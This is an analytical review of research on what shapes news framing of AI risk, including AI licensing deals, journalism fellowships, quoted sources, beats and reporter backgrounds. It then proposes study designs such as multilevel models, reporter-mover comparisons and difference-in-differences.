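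The best parallel to a licensing deal is advertising, because in both cases the outlet covers a company that pays it. Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them regularly over the previous two years. The effect was larger for more serious recalls, where the manufacturer had most to lose. It was weaker where newspapers competed for readers, and stronger where they were losing advertising to online platforms.

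This last result is a concern for publishers that signed AI deals because their advertising income was falling. But any pressure from a licensing deal may be weaker for most of its term, because a five-year contract protects the publisher until renewal approaches, whereas an advertiser can leave next month. The study also measured how much newspapers covered a recall, not how they framed it.

Repeating the recall study for AI would be difficult. Recalls are on the public record whether or not a newspaper reports them, so the researchers could see what each newspaper left out. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database would probably miss a harm that no outlet covered. Lawsuits and regulators' decisions against AI companies would make a better list of events.

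For grants, the closest research is a 2019 study by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright, who drew on 74 interviews with journalists at non-profit international news outlets and staff at the foundations that fund them. The foundations did not try to dictate content, but their funding led journalists to take on more tasks outside reporting and produce longer stories on particular issues that were not in the day's news. This supports the idea that grants affect which subjects journalists cover. It also suggests that Tarbell's grants could influence coverage even if its account of its firewall is accurate. However, interviews are a poor way to detect self-censorship, since people may not notice it or want to admit it. Tarbell's fellows also mostly work at outlets with other income, which should make those outlets less dependent on the donor than a small non-profit is.

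The studies make it likely that payment can alter coverage, especially when an owner is in control or when the story threatens the company that pays. They do not show how large the effect would be on AI coverage, and none of them distinguishes between the catastrophic, bias, labor and misinformation frames.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing outlets that have licensing deals with outlets that don't is partly comparing big newspapers with small or partisan sites, which already covered AI differently. In May 2024 Tani reported that OpenAI had made deals with large establishment publishers from the centre-left to the centre-right, while the *Daily Caller* and *The Daily Wire* on the right and *HuffPost* on the left had none. According to CJR, OpenAI said in a leaked pitch that it was seeking "select, high-quality" publishers. If a researcher finds that outlets with deals write fewer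 articles blaming AI companies, much of that difference could therefore have existed before anyone signed.

Being left out of licensing deals can also affect an outlet's coverage. Neil Patel, the publisher of the *Daily Caller*'s news foundation, told Semafor that by ignoring conservative outlets, AI companies would create "shockingly biased AI systems". His comment frames AI risk as a problem of bias, and the lack of a deal helped prompt it. If excluded outlets become more critical, the gap between their coverage and that of outlets with deals will widen, even if the deals have not softened anyone's coverage.

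Outlets that negotiated with an AI company but did not sign are a fairer comparison than those the company never approached. *The New York Times* and CNN both held talks with OpenAI. Such outlets may have ended talks because their managers already distrusted the company, so a researcher also needs to know how they covered it before the talks.

There are also fewer separate licensing decisions than the number of articles suggests. CJR counted nearly 20 media groups with OpenAI deals by December 2025. A sample might include thousands of articles from a dozen News Corp titles, but News Corp made a single licensing decision for all of them.

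Fellowships raise a similar problem because reporters choose to apply. Tarbell advertised its 2026 fellowship on a forum for effective altruists (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*), though it also recruited journalists more widely. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to see and respond to such a notice.

Fellows could use the catastrophic frame more often than other AI reporters even if the fellowship changed nobody's writing. Suppose reporters who worry about catastrophe use the frame in 20 percent of their AI articles, and other reporters use it in 5 percent. If 60 percent of fellows are worried, compared with 20 percent of other AI reporters, and all write equally often, fellows will use the frame in 14 percent of their AI articles and non-fellows in 8 percent.

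A fellowship can still change what readers see. If a newsroom's own staff write 100 AI articles a year, 8 of them with the catastrophic frame, and fellows add 50 articles, 7 of them with the frame, the number with the frame rises from 8 to 15. The share rises only from 8 to 10 percent. But if the newsroom would otherwise have hired its own reporters to write those 50 articles, 4 of them would have had the frame anyway, and the fellowship accounts for 3 extra articles instead of 7. The effect depends on what the newsroom would have done without the money, which is hard to know at a company like NBC that was laying people off when its fellow arrived.

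## Reporters, their beats and their sources

Reporters who write about AI often call the people who built the system they are covering. These people usually know the most about it and have the most to gain from a favorable article. Studies of quoted sources give fairly strong evidence about the balance of good and bad news in an article, less about which danger it stresses, and very little about how a reporter's training or career affects the coverage.

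### Sources with a stake in the product

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or on its risks, problems and shortcomings. They also recorded whether the people quoted were invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the AI product or research under discussion. A university scientist describing her own program counted as invested, as did the company selling it.

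| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| No invested source, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Because the samples are small, the true shares of benefit-led articles in the top and bottom rows could be as close as 58 and 26 percent, but they would still be 32 points apart.

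A source's stake mattered much more than their employer. Benefits dominated 51 percent of the articles that quoted someone from a company and 43 percent of those that quoted an outside expert. These groups overlap heavily. Of the 208 articles, 155 quoted company people and 134 quoted outside experts, so at least 81 quoted both. Many of the outside experts were describing their own inventions. Sorting sources only into "industry" and "university" would miss most of the pattern.

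The share of articles dominated by benefits also varied by newspaper. It was 58 percent in *The Wall Street Journal*, 38 percent in *The New York Times* and 29 percent in *The Washington Post*. This can explain only part of the 59-point gap between sources. If sources made no difference within each newspaper, the gap could be at most 29 points, even if one group of articles came entirely from the *Journal* and the other entirely from the *Post*.

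One result suggests that the newspapers' choice of sources doesn't explain all of the difference between them. Among articles that quoted only invested sources, 38 percent of those in the *Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent of those in the *Journal*, because *Times* reporters more often added their own criticism. But only 52 articles in the whole study quoted invested sources alone, so a few articles could change either percentage a good deal, and the choice of sources could still explain the whole difference.

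These figures are closer to a measure of tone than of risk framing. An article can stress AI's drawbacks simply because the software works badly, and 53 percent of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. About a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and 9 percent mentioned fake news or deepfakes. Only five articles, or 2.4 percent, mentioned fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Some articles even described AI's slow progress as good because it preserved jobs.

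The labor frame is broader than fear of mass unemployment, so the count of five articles is probably too low. Vicsek and colleagues do not report which dangers appeared alongside which sources. Their coded data are public, so another researcher could check whether articles with invested sources mention bias less often. Five articles are too few for the same check on job loss.

### Whether the source or the story comes first

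Sources can plausibly shape an article, because they supply its facts, examples and vocabulary. In the American sample, the most extravagant claims for AI usually took up one or two sentences and were connected to people with a stake in the product. Articles that quoted only such people were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that quoted only people with no stake.

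But whom a reporter calls also depends on the kind of story. Reporters call the company about a product launch, and lawyers and campaigners about a lawsuit. The coding rule strengthens this connection because it counts a person as invested only in a product or project that the article discusses. An article about regulation in general will therefore tend to be in the bottom row of the table, as will a column that quotes nobody.

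The type of story alone could explain the published figures. Suppose that benefits dominate 80 percent of product stories and 10 percent of all other stories, regardless of whom the reporter quotes. If 45 of the 52 articles with only invested sources were product stories, and only one of the 41 articles with no invested source was, then benefits would dominate about 37 of the 52 and 5 of the 41, as Vicsek and colleagues found. The actual number of product stories in each group is unknown, but the assumption about the 41 is plausible because few reporters write about a new product without quoting someone behind it.

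British evidence also suggests that the choice of story affects which sources reporters quote. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* found that industry supplied the largest group of sources in six British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. If most stories begin with a company's announcement, they are likely to quote people from companies. Advising reporters to call more critics would then change the mix of sources less than deciding to cover fewer announcements.

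*AI hype in journalism*, a summary of more recent research, reports that journalists writing about automation used to rely on government officials, but moved to technology executives once the subject became "AI". This account is second-hand, but if it is right, the label may have influenced which sources journalists chose. The sources could also have changed because different people were making the news.

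Counting the sources in an article can also mislead researchers about what those sources said. Vicsek and colleagues found that costs dominated 63 percent of the articles that quoted politicians or government officials. Zai and colleagues, who recorded each speaker's position, found that politicians and business figures were the most euphoric groups. The studies covered different countries and newspapers, but both findings could be true of the same articles, because a minister can praise AI in a story mostly about its dangers. A study of sources should record each speaker's position separately from the article's.

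### Who gets quoted

Journalists voiced most of the frames in the hand-coded articles from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Of the remaining frames, business figures voiced 36 percent, scientists 31 percent, experts from outside science 17 percent and politicians 9 percent. Scientists were therefore nearly as prominent as business figures, a more mixed picture than the British study suggests.

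Zai and colleagues combined citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science into one category, civil society, which was the most critical. When its members made sweeping claims about AI, they were more likely to predict ruin than salvation. Scientists also made many sweeping claims, but theirs were mostly hopeful. In these articles, which date from November 2020 to November 2022, campaigners were therefore a likelier source of the catastrophic frame than computer scientists.

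In Canadian coverage of AI, a few scientists were unusually prominent. For *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021, and used software to list the people named in them. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* that Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal research institute Mila, was named nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-mentioned critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. Social scientists were almost absent. One journalist asked who could be better to talk to about AI "other than the one who is actually making it".

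The Canadian team concludes that the press heard too little from critics, and the contrast between Bengio and Hawking supports this. The claim that reporters interviewed the same experts "over and over again" has weaker support. Bengio is named in 344 articles, less than 5 percent of the collection, though the collection is broad because the search accepted any article containing "algorithm". The software also counted everyone an article named, whether or not it quoted them. The same problem made politicians look too prominent when Zai and colleagues coded speakers by machine.

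A common complaint about AI coverage in general is that it depends on industry sources. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that these sources tend to lead coverage and that journalists often take claims about what AI can do at face value. The American newspapers are a partial exception. Vicsek and colleagues found more articles expressing disappointment with AI than hyping it, even though 167 of the 208 articles (80 percent) quoted someone with a stake in the product.

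### Business, technology and politics beats

Nearly 45 percent of the French-language articles in the Canadian collection ran in the business pages. The English-language files did not record the section. Dandurand and his co-authors argue that business desks are poorly equipped to investigate the inequalities and injustices that AI can cause, and one of the journalists they interviewed agreed that technology coverage presents a lot "through the prism of business". This is plausible, but the share of articles in the business pages cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require comparing how often business and other desks at the same newspaper used each frame.

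Specialist outlets offer an indirect comparison of beats, since everyone at an investors' site in effect covers business. Imbrie and colleagues published counts of their four frames for each outlet. "World without work" is close to the labor frame, while "killer robots" is about autonomous weapons and only partly overlaps with the catastrophic frame. The table shows what share of each outlet's frames belonged to each type from 2012 to 2020.

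| Outlet | Main readers | Frames found | Killer robots | World without work | Economic gold rush | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | General | 312 | 39% | 25% | 2% | 34% |
| CQ Roll Call | People who follow the US Congress | 62 | 35% | 21% | 11% | 32% |
| *Wired* | Technology enthusiasts | 44 | 34% | 9% | 7% | 50% |
| ZDNet | Technology professionals | 48 | 8% | 6% | 15% | 71% |
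| TheStreet | Investors | 171 | 7% | 8% | 22% | 64% |
| Morningstar | Investors | 199 | 2% | 9% | 33% | 56% |
| Seeking Alpha | Investors | 221 | 1% | 48% | 36% | 14% |

All three investors' sites wrote little about killer robots and a good deal about the wealth AI might bring. But nearly half of the frames at Seeking Alpha concerned AI replacing jobs, compared with fewer than a tenth at Morningstar and TheStreet. This gives little support to the suspicion that business reporters favour the labor frame. The two technology outlets also differed, with *Wired* writing about killer robots four times as often as ZDNet, relative to the other frames.

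The counting method could explain some of the oddities. A program found the frames by matching phrases, and it counted "fourth industrial revolution" towards a world without work, so an enthusiastic article about factory automation could be classed as a warning about jobs. The small outlets also contributed few cases, so the figures for *Wired* and ZDNet could easily change with a larger sample.

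*The Wall Street Journal* emphasized economic benefits more than the other two newspapers in the American study did, which could reflect its politics as much as its business beat. Some of its articles mainly attacked AI hype, so its interest in business did not always make its coverage credulous.

Nguyen and Hekman suggest that mainstream newspapers are slightly more critical of AI than the technology press, possibly because *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* lean left. But of the two technology sites, *Wired* had a tone score closer to *The Guardian*'s than to *Gizmodo*'s, so covering technology does not by itself explain *Gizmodo*'s positive tone.

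In the same study, the risks that articles mentioned varied with their subject. Bias came up in 55.5 percent of stories about AI weapons, 39.8 percent about automation and work, and 30.1 percent about business and finance. A politics or defence reporter who writes mostly about AI weapons will probably mention bias more than a business reporter will. However, Nguyen and Hekman used the articles' vocabulary both to sort them by subject and to detect the risks. A word such as "discrimination" could have counted towards both, which would exaggerate the link. The desk that commissioned an article would be a better measure of its subject, because it does not depend on the wording.

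Comparing desks also requires comparing the same kinds of article. *Mainframes*, an earlier study by Imbrie's team at CSET, an American research centre, found that writers in the military publication *Defense One* used the idea of an AI race to criticise or to urge action more often than writers at the news agency Reuters did. *Defense One* publishes analysis and opinion as well as news, so the difference may come from the mix of articles rather than from how defence reporters think.

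### The reporter's own background

A few people write a large share of AI news. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors for the 3,098 articles they studied, an average of fewer than three articles each. But Cade Metz wrote close to 200 for *Wired* and *The New York Times*, about one in six of the 1,148 articles from those two outlets. Tom Simonite at *Wired* and George Dvorsky at *Gizmodo* were also unusually productive. At *The Guardian*, only a few authors wrote more than 20 articles.

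If one reporter writes this much, an outlet's apparent style may partly be that reporter's own. Comparing Metz's articles before and after he changed employer could help separate the two. If his framing stayed the same, that would suggest the reporter matters more, and if it changed to match his new colleagues', the newsroom would be a more likely explanation. Nguyen and Hekman mapped who wrote for which outlet but did not compare the writers' frames. Imbrie and colleagues write that they tracked which authors used each frame, but they report no results for authors.

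The Canadian team expects technical training to make reporters less favourable to AI. In its view, reporters need enough technical knowledge to challenge an expert's claims, and having it lets them ask sharper questions. They might then write more about systems that fail and less about AI as a revolution. Training could also have the opposite effect, by making reporters more sympathetic to the engineers they interview.

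Training may also matter less than the time and space reporters have. One Canadian journalist said there was "only room for so much depth about technical issues", and a reporter's knowledge does not help readers if editors cut the passages that use it. Another journalist's impression was that journalists present new technology in a very "wow" way 90 percent of the time.

The Canadian interviews covered each journalist's biography, but 14 people are too few to compare by background. Seven specialised in technology, four in business, two in politics and one in art. Thirteen were men and 13 were white. The researchers say this reflects who covers AI in the established Canadian press. With so few women and minority reporters, the sample can't show whether either group writes more about bias. Nguyen and Hekman recorded authors' gender and found a clear male majority, but they did not report whether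 men and women mentioned different risks.

### Three kinds of proximity to labs

A reporter can be close to AI labs through sources, location or career, and having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A reporter in London may speak to OpenAI staff every week, while one who lives near the company's San Francisco offices may cover city hall. A reporter who once worked at an AI company may no longer have any contacts there.

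Articles usually name their sources, which makes sources easier to study than reporters or beats. But quotations don't show background conversations, early access to products, or calls that the company refused. They may even give the wrong impression of access, since a reporter can quote a spokesperson's two-line denial without having spoken to any of the company's researchers.

In Canada, location seems to have influenced which AI expert newspapers mentioned more often, but not what they wrote about the technology. Blottiere (2023), a thesis connected with the Canadian project, describes Montreal as a nationally and internationally important centre of AI research. French-language newspapers mentioned Montreal's Bengio more often, while English-language ones mentioned Toronto's Geoffrey Hinton. However, Dandurand et al. found no significant differences between French and English coverage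 of AI.

This is weak evidence against an effect of location in general, since Montreal and Toronto both have major AI laboratories and both received public money for them. A better comparison would include newspapers from cities with little or no AI industry. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, ask why the established press reports so few of the disputes in research on AI. Local pride is one possible answer, but a shortage of critical sources would produce the same result in any city.

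Career is the hardest to study, because an article does not list its author's past jobs. A reporter who used to work for an AI company might still have friends and shares in it, or might have left in anger. Costs dominated 56 percent of the American articles that quoted a former employee as a source, compared with 30 percent of those that quoted a current company or business figure. Several of the articles quoting former employees featured Timnit Gebru, who had left Google's ethical AI team after a dispute. Reporters look for former employees who have something to complain about, so the figure is weak evidence of how those who become journalists cover AI. A Tarbell fellowship does not count as career proximity, since a fellow may never have worked for an AI company.

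### Whether access softens coverage or spreads alarm

Access could make a reporter less critical. Companies decide who gets an interview or an early look at a new model, and a reporter who needs those things may hesitate to accuse a company of harm. Even without such pressure, regular contact may lead a reporter to see the subject as the company's engineers do.

The rival prediction is that reporters with access to AI companies use catastrophic frames more often, because people inside those companies worry about catastrophe. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and staff at Anthropic supported him, reporters got warnings of extinction from the kind of people a well-connected reporter would call.

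| Kind of proximity | If it softens coverage | If it spreads alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Fewer frames that blame the company | More catastrophic frames, mostly in the words of lab staff |
| Location | More stories about local success | More stories about fears common among local researchers |
| Career | Less criticism of a former employer | More catastrophic frames, if the reporter shared colleagues' fears |

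Both predictions can be right about the same article. A researcher who warns that AI might kill everyone can blame competition between companies or countries without criticizing her employer. An article based on her warning would then have a catastrophic frame but no criticism of the company. Coders who record only whether the article is negative about AI would count it as evidence against softening, so they also need to record whom it blames.

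Whether reporters' access to people who build AI leads to alarmed coverage seems to depend on the year. In 2021–22, four out of five articles in the American study quoted an invested source, but hardly any mentioned a threat to human existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and writers who did use them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Contact with AI developers was clearly not enough to produce catastrophic frames at that time.

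Bengio and Hinton, the two best-known Canadian sources, later changed their message. Dandurand and colleagues describe them as advocates of AI with a professional interest in its success, which fits the period up to 2021. In the spring of 2023, Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and Hinton left Google to warn about AI. A reporter who kept calling the same two men would have gone from getting optimistic quotes to getting alarming ones. Data from before 2022 therefore cannot settle how access to these sources affects coverage now. An analysis that pools the two periods could miss an effect because the optimism and the alarm cancel out.

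Some industry figures expressed alarm earlier. Between 2012 and 2020, articles with the "killer robots" frame mentioned Elon Musk, who runs several technology companies, more often than anyone else. But he was also one of the most famous people in the world, and a mention does not mean he supplied the frame.

### The claim that warnings serve the industry

Critics of coverage about AI catastrophe often say that it helps the companies it seems to accuse. Dandurand and colleagues made a version of this argument about the pause letter, writing that coverage of it drew attention away from documented harms such as racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. They also thought the letter promoted "responsible AI", a label under which companies adopt vague, voluntary principles that nobody can enforce. In their view, the letter divided AI into a dangerous kind that nobody can control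 and a responsible kind that the same experts would go on building.

Other critics, including Bode, add that a warning can work as an advertisement, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Vicsek and colleagues borrow the communication scholar Clea Bourne's term "doomsday hype" for coverage that combines enormous expectations of AI with warnings of catastrophe. Bode and Bonilla also suspected companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

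These are separate claims and need different evidence. A warning could distract readers from discrimination without raising a company's share price, and it could also lead to regulation that hurts the company. Even if a company did benefit, its staff could be sincere and the danger real, just as a drug company can profit from warnings about a real disease.

One reply is that the industry usually prefers to talk about the threat from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the biggest technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". It would be strange for a leading investor to argue against the rules that extinction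 warnings inspire if those warnings were the industry's best sales pitch. Transformer is published by the Tarbell Center and has its own interest here, but anyone can check its account against the advertisements and hearings, which are public.

Press releases partly support the reply, because they show what companies pay to spread. In the study by Imbrie and colleagues, the three press-release services that supplied so many of the "economic gold rush" frames and so few of the "killer robots" frames also supplied 30 percent of the "competition" frames but only 11 percent of the "world without work" frames. Companies evidently preferred to promise wealth and victory. The competition figure may be inflated, since the program counted business rivalry as well as rivalry between countries. The data also end in 2020, before the heads of leading AI companies publicly warned of extinction. In addition,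 an executive who wants to sound alarming can give an interview instead of issuing a press release.

The reply is strongest for people who gave something up to speak, such as Coxon, and weaker for executives who warn about AI while raising money to build it. Even the proposed pause would have hurt the leading developer most and given its rivals time to catch up, so a signatory with a competing project could have been both frightened and self-interested.

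Content analysis can record the remedy a source proposes when warning about AI, but it cannot reveal the source's motives. Stopping all companies from training large models would cost an AI company money. A licence that only large companies can afford may help those companies, and telling the public to trust the most careful laboratory is close to advertising it. Entman's definition of a frame includes the remedy, and here the remedy is the part that best distinguishes warnings that could serve the industry from those that would not. Coders should record it together with the speaker's employer, since the same proposal may help one AI company and harm another.

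## Designing a study that can tell the predictors apart

In 2021–22 *The Wall Street Journal* covered AI more favourably than *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post* did, but we cannot tell why from its tone alone. The *Journal* specialises in business, leans right and belongs to News Corp, which licenses its articles to OpenAI. Its staff and readers differ too. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, 2026) matched reporters to voter records and found that the share of Republicans at the *Journal* was roughly twice that at the *Times*. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that readers' preferences accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in American newspapers' political slant, and that the owner's identity accounted for far less.

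The *Journal*'s deal with OpenAI dates from 2024, so it cannot explain the paper's coverage from two years earlier. Every article since then comes from a newspaper that is business-minded, leans right and has a deal with OpenAI, so reading another thousand of them would not show which of these features affects the framing.

Other outlets combine the features differently. The *New York Post* shares the *Journal*'s owner, licensing deal and right-leaning politics, but it is a general tabloid. *Business Insider* covers business and belongs to a company with AI deals, but it leans left. The *Daily Caller* leans right and had no deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Each still differs from the *Journal* in several ways, so a study needs many outlets and a statistical model that includes all the features.

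### A model of whether an article has a frame

Let p be the probability that an article has a particular frame, such as the labor frame. A multilevel logistic model for p is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁·country + b₂·leaning + b₃·funding + b₄·beat + b₅·background + b₆·article type + outlet + reporter + month

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Using it keeps p between 0 and 1, whatever the numbers on the right add up to. The terms on the right have these meanings:

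- The baseline, a, sets the odds for a reference article, such as a news story by a general reporter at an unfunded American outlet of the centre.
- Country, leaning and funding describe the outlet. Funding can change, so the researcher records it month by month.
- Beat and background describe the reporter. Background here includes closeness to AI companies, such as a past job at one.
- Article type separates news from opinion and staff writing from wire copy.
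- The outlet term covers whatever else makes an outlet's articles alike, such as an editor who dislikes stories about extinction.
- The reporter term does the same for one person's articles, wherever they appear.
- The month term covers events that reach every newsroom at once, such as the resignation of Jacob Coxon in September 2026.

Each b measures how much its predictor shifts the log odds. If b₃ is −0.2, funding lowers a frame's share from 30 to 26 percent, but a rarer frame's only from 5 to about 4.1 percent.

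Reporters write for several outlets and outlets employ several reporters, so neither group is nested within the other. Leckie (2019) explains in *Cross-classified multilevel models* that leaving out one grouping usually overstates the importance of the other. Without reporter terms, a model's estimate for *Wired* would include the habits of its most productive writers. Adding the terms helps only if some reporters have written for more than one outlet. Otherwise, each outlet's estimate will still include whatever its reporters have in common.

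The variances of the outlet and reporter terms are useful results in themselves. *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects* (2016), which tests ways to fit this kind of model, treats a variance of 0.01 as low and 0.25 as sizeable. If a frame appears in 10 percent of articles at a typical outlet, a variance of 0.01 would put most outlets between about 9 and 11 percent, and 0.25 would put most between about 6 and 15 percent. Leckie notes that R and Stata can both fit crossed models, and that Bayesian methods are often much faster when the outcome is yes or no or the data have many crossed groupings.

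The model's estimates can still be confounded, because it assumes that the outlet terms are unrelated to the predictors. If outlets with cautious editors are more likely both to sign licensing deals and to avoid catastrophic frames, the estimated effect of the deals will include the effect of the editors' caution. A researcher can drop this assumption by giving each outlet its own fixed baseline, so that the model compares each outlet only with itself at other times. But this gives no estimate for country or political leaning, which hardly ever change, so the evidence for those two predictors will always be weaker than for predictors that change during the study.

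### Why controlling for sources can hide an effect

Quoted sources are strongly associated with tone, but another predictor may affect tone by influencing whom outlets quote. Adding sources to the model could then hide part of that predictor's effect.

Suppose a licensing deal leads reporters to quote AI companies more often, so that 60 of every 100 AI articles at licensed outlets quote only invested sources, compared with 40 at other outlets. Suppose also that at all outlets, 10 percent of the articles that quote only invested sources blame an AI company for some harm, as do 40 percent of the rest. Licensed outlets then publish 6 + 16 = 22 critical articles per hundred and the others publish 4 + 24 = 28, so the deal has reduced the number of critical articles by 6 per hundred. But a comparison of articles with the same kind of sources would miss this effect, because within each kind, the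 same percentage of articles is critical at licensed and other outlets.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that the cause itself may have changed "almost always a bad idea". Its example is studying how education affects wages only among people with jobs, when education also affects who gets a job. Researchers who collect only articles about harm make the same mistake. Suppose an outlet publishes 30 articles about harm from AI, and 10 of them blame OpenAI. After a deal with OpenAI, its editors drop half of the harm articles, including half of those that blame OpenAI. Readers now see 5 articles that blame OpenAI instead of 10, but the share of harm articles that blame it is still one in three.

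Leaving sources out of the analysis can also mislead. Outlets that already relied on AI companies for quotes may have changed how they framed AI risk in 2023 simply because people at those companies began to sound alarmed. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) show in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* that dropping such a variable amounts to assuming that it never mattered. One remedy they propose is to control for the variable's earlier value, here the mix of sources each outlet quoted before its deal. This works only if outlets with the same earlier mix would have gone on quoting similar people without a deal. In their study of how job loss affects earnings, their methods gave effects roughly 30 percent smaller than either including workers' later occupations or ignoring occupation.

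### Funded fellows and staff reporters in the same newsroom

When a Tarbell fellow and a staff reporter cover AI for the same newsroom in the same month, they share an owner, editors, readers and news events. The outlet's country, politics and licensing deals therefore cannot explain a difference in how they frame AI risk. The researcher calculates the difference between fellow and staff framing for each newsroom and month, then averages the differences.

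The comparison assumes that editors give the two reporters similar assignments and that the fellow's arrival does not change what colleagues write. Both assumptions could easily fail. If a newsroom runs six stories with a catastrophic frame every quarter, whoever is on the staff, and editors assign all six to the fellow, the gap between fellow and staff will be very large even though readers see no more of these stories than before. The researcher should also check whether the newsroom's total number of such stories changed after the fellow arrived.

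Even with identical assignments, the gap would combine the effect of the fellowship with the views of the people who apply for one. The fellows' earlier articles help separate the two. A fellow who wrote about extinction just as often before the fellowship has not changed because of it. Articles written after a newsroom hires its fellow provide another comparison, because the donor has stopped paying but the reporter, desk and editors are the same. Unsuccessful finalists would be a better comparison still, because they wanted the fellowship and nearly got it, but a researcher would need the Tarbell Center's help to identify them.

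### Reporters who change outlet

Reporters who change jobs, as Cade Metz did, can help to separate a reporter's own habits from those of the newsroom.

Suppose the bias frame appears in 10 percent of AI articles at one outlet and 30 percent at another. A reporter moves from the first to the second, and the share of their AI articles that use the frame rises from 12 to 24 percent. That 12-point rise is 60 percent of the 20-point gap between the outlets. A higher percentage means the newsroom matters more.

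Boxell and his co-authors used this design to study political slant in more than nine million articles that 279 American newspapers published between 2013 and 2018. They trained a language model on articles that politicians had shared on Twitter to estimate whether a Republican or a Democrat was more likely to share a given text. Reporters who changed outlets closed, on average, 77 percent of the gap in slant between the old outlet and the new one. The margin of error excluded both 0 and 100 percent, so newsrooms seem to matter more than individual reporters, but individuals still matter. An earlier study they cite, which compared eight online outlets, found that reporters adapted less.

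Boxell and colleagues point out that the 23 percent that reporters keep could come from their contacts, expertise or writing style rather than their ideology. This is useful for a study of AI risk coverage, because contacts at AI companies are one of the predictors it would test. But slant is different from framing, and nobody knows whether reporters adapt their coverage of AI to the same extent.

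The design assumes that nothing else relevant changes when a reporter moves. A reporter who leaves a technology site for a newspaper's politics desk changes beat as well as outlet. Reporters may also move because their views have already changed, which would show up as a drift in their articles before the move. Boxell and colleagues found no significant drift of that kind.

Reporters who change outlets may also be unusual. Those who had written for both the *Journal* and the *Times* differed less between the two papers than the full staffs did. Their moves may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen to a typical *Times* reporter at the *Journal*.

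Two of the study's rules are worth copying. It counted a move only if the reporter had written at least five articles in a row at each outlet, which excludes most freelancers. It also left each reporter's own articles out of the outlet averages. Without that rule, a study would compare a reporter as productive as Metz partly with himself.

Studying reporters who change outlets can separate the reporter's influence on framing from the outlet's, but it cannot show which feature of the outlet made the difference, because the new outlet may have different politics, a different owner and a different licensing deal.

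### Outlets before and after a licensing deal

A researcher can isolate the deal's effect by comparing the same outlets' coverage before and after they sign, and using outlets that did not sign to estimate how that coverage would have changed anyway. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The invented figures below give the share of AI articles that blame an AI company for some harm.

| | Before | After | Change |
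|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets that signed a deal | 30% | 26% | −4 points |
| Outlets without a deal | 32% | 31% | −1 point |
| Estimated effect of the deal | | | −3 points |

Critical articles also became slightly rarer at outlets that hadn't signed a deal, so the deal accounts for only 3 of the 4 points. This calculation assumes that without the deal, both groups would have changed by the same amount. No data can prove that, but it is more plausible if the two groups moved in parallel for a year or two before the deal.

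*Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) is a good model. It examines News Corp's purchase of *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2007. The share of front-page stories about politics rose from 30 to 47 percent at the *Journal* and from 60 to 67 percent at *The New York Times*, so the *Journal*'s extra increase was about 10 points. The 2008 presidential election was the obvious rival explanation, since it might have affected a business newspaper more than one that already covered politics heavily. Archer and Clinton checked this by looking at months from the 2004 election, by removing every story about the campaign, and by comparing the *Journal* with *USA Today* and *The Washington Post*. The *Journal*'s extra increase remained, although it was no longer statistically significant in one of the comparisons with the *Post*.

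Another study of the same sale, *Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage*, found that the *Journal*'s tone towards News Corp's competitors became more negative relative to coverage in the *Times*. This is closer to the AI question because it concerns how a newspaper covers companies in which its owner has an interest.

A simple comparison could have misled researchers about News Corp. DellaVigna and Hermle (2017) found in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* that its outlets rated films from 20th Century Fox, then a sister company, higher than films from other studios. After they accounted for differences in taste, using ratings that individuals had posted online, they found no sign of bias, apparently because News Corp's reviewers liked the kind of film Fox made.

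For AI coverage, the most useful extra check is to count criticism of the paying company separately from criticism of its rivals. If the share of articles blaming OpenAI falls by 3 points and the share blaming Google does not, the deal with OpenAI is a plausible cause. If both fall equally, the outlet has probably become less critical of AI companies in general, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the deal.

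The comparison outlets need as much care as the licensed ones, because some have other ties to OpenAI and others are suing it. According to Axios, OpenAI also provides grants and training to local newsrooms through the trade group WAN-IFRA. If a lawsuit made the comparison outlets more critical, so that their share rose from 32 to 34 percent, the estimated effect would double to −6 points even if the licensed outlets changed no further.

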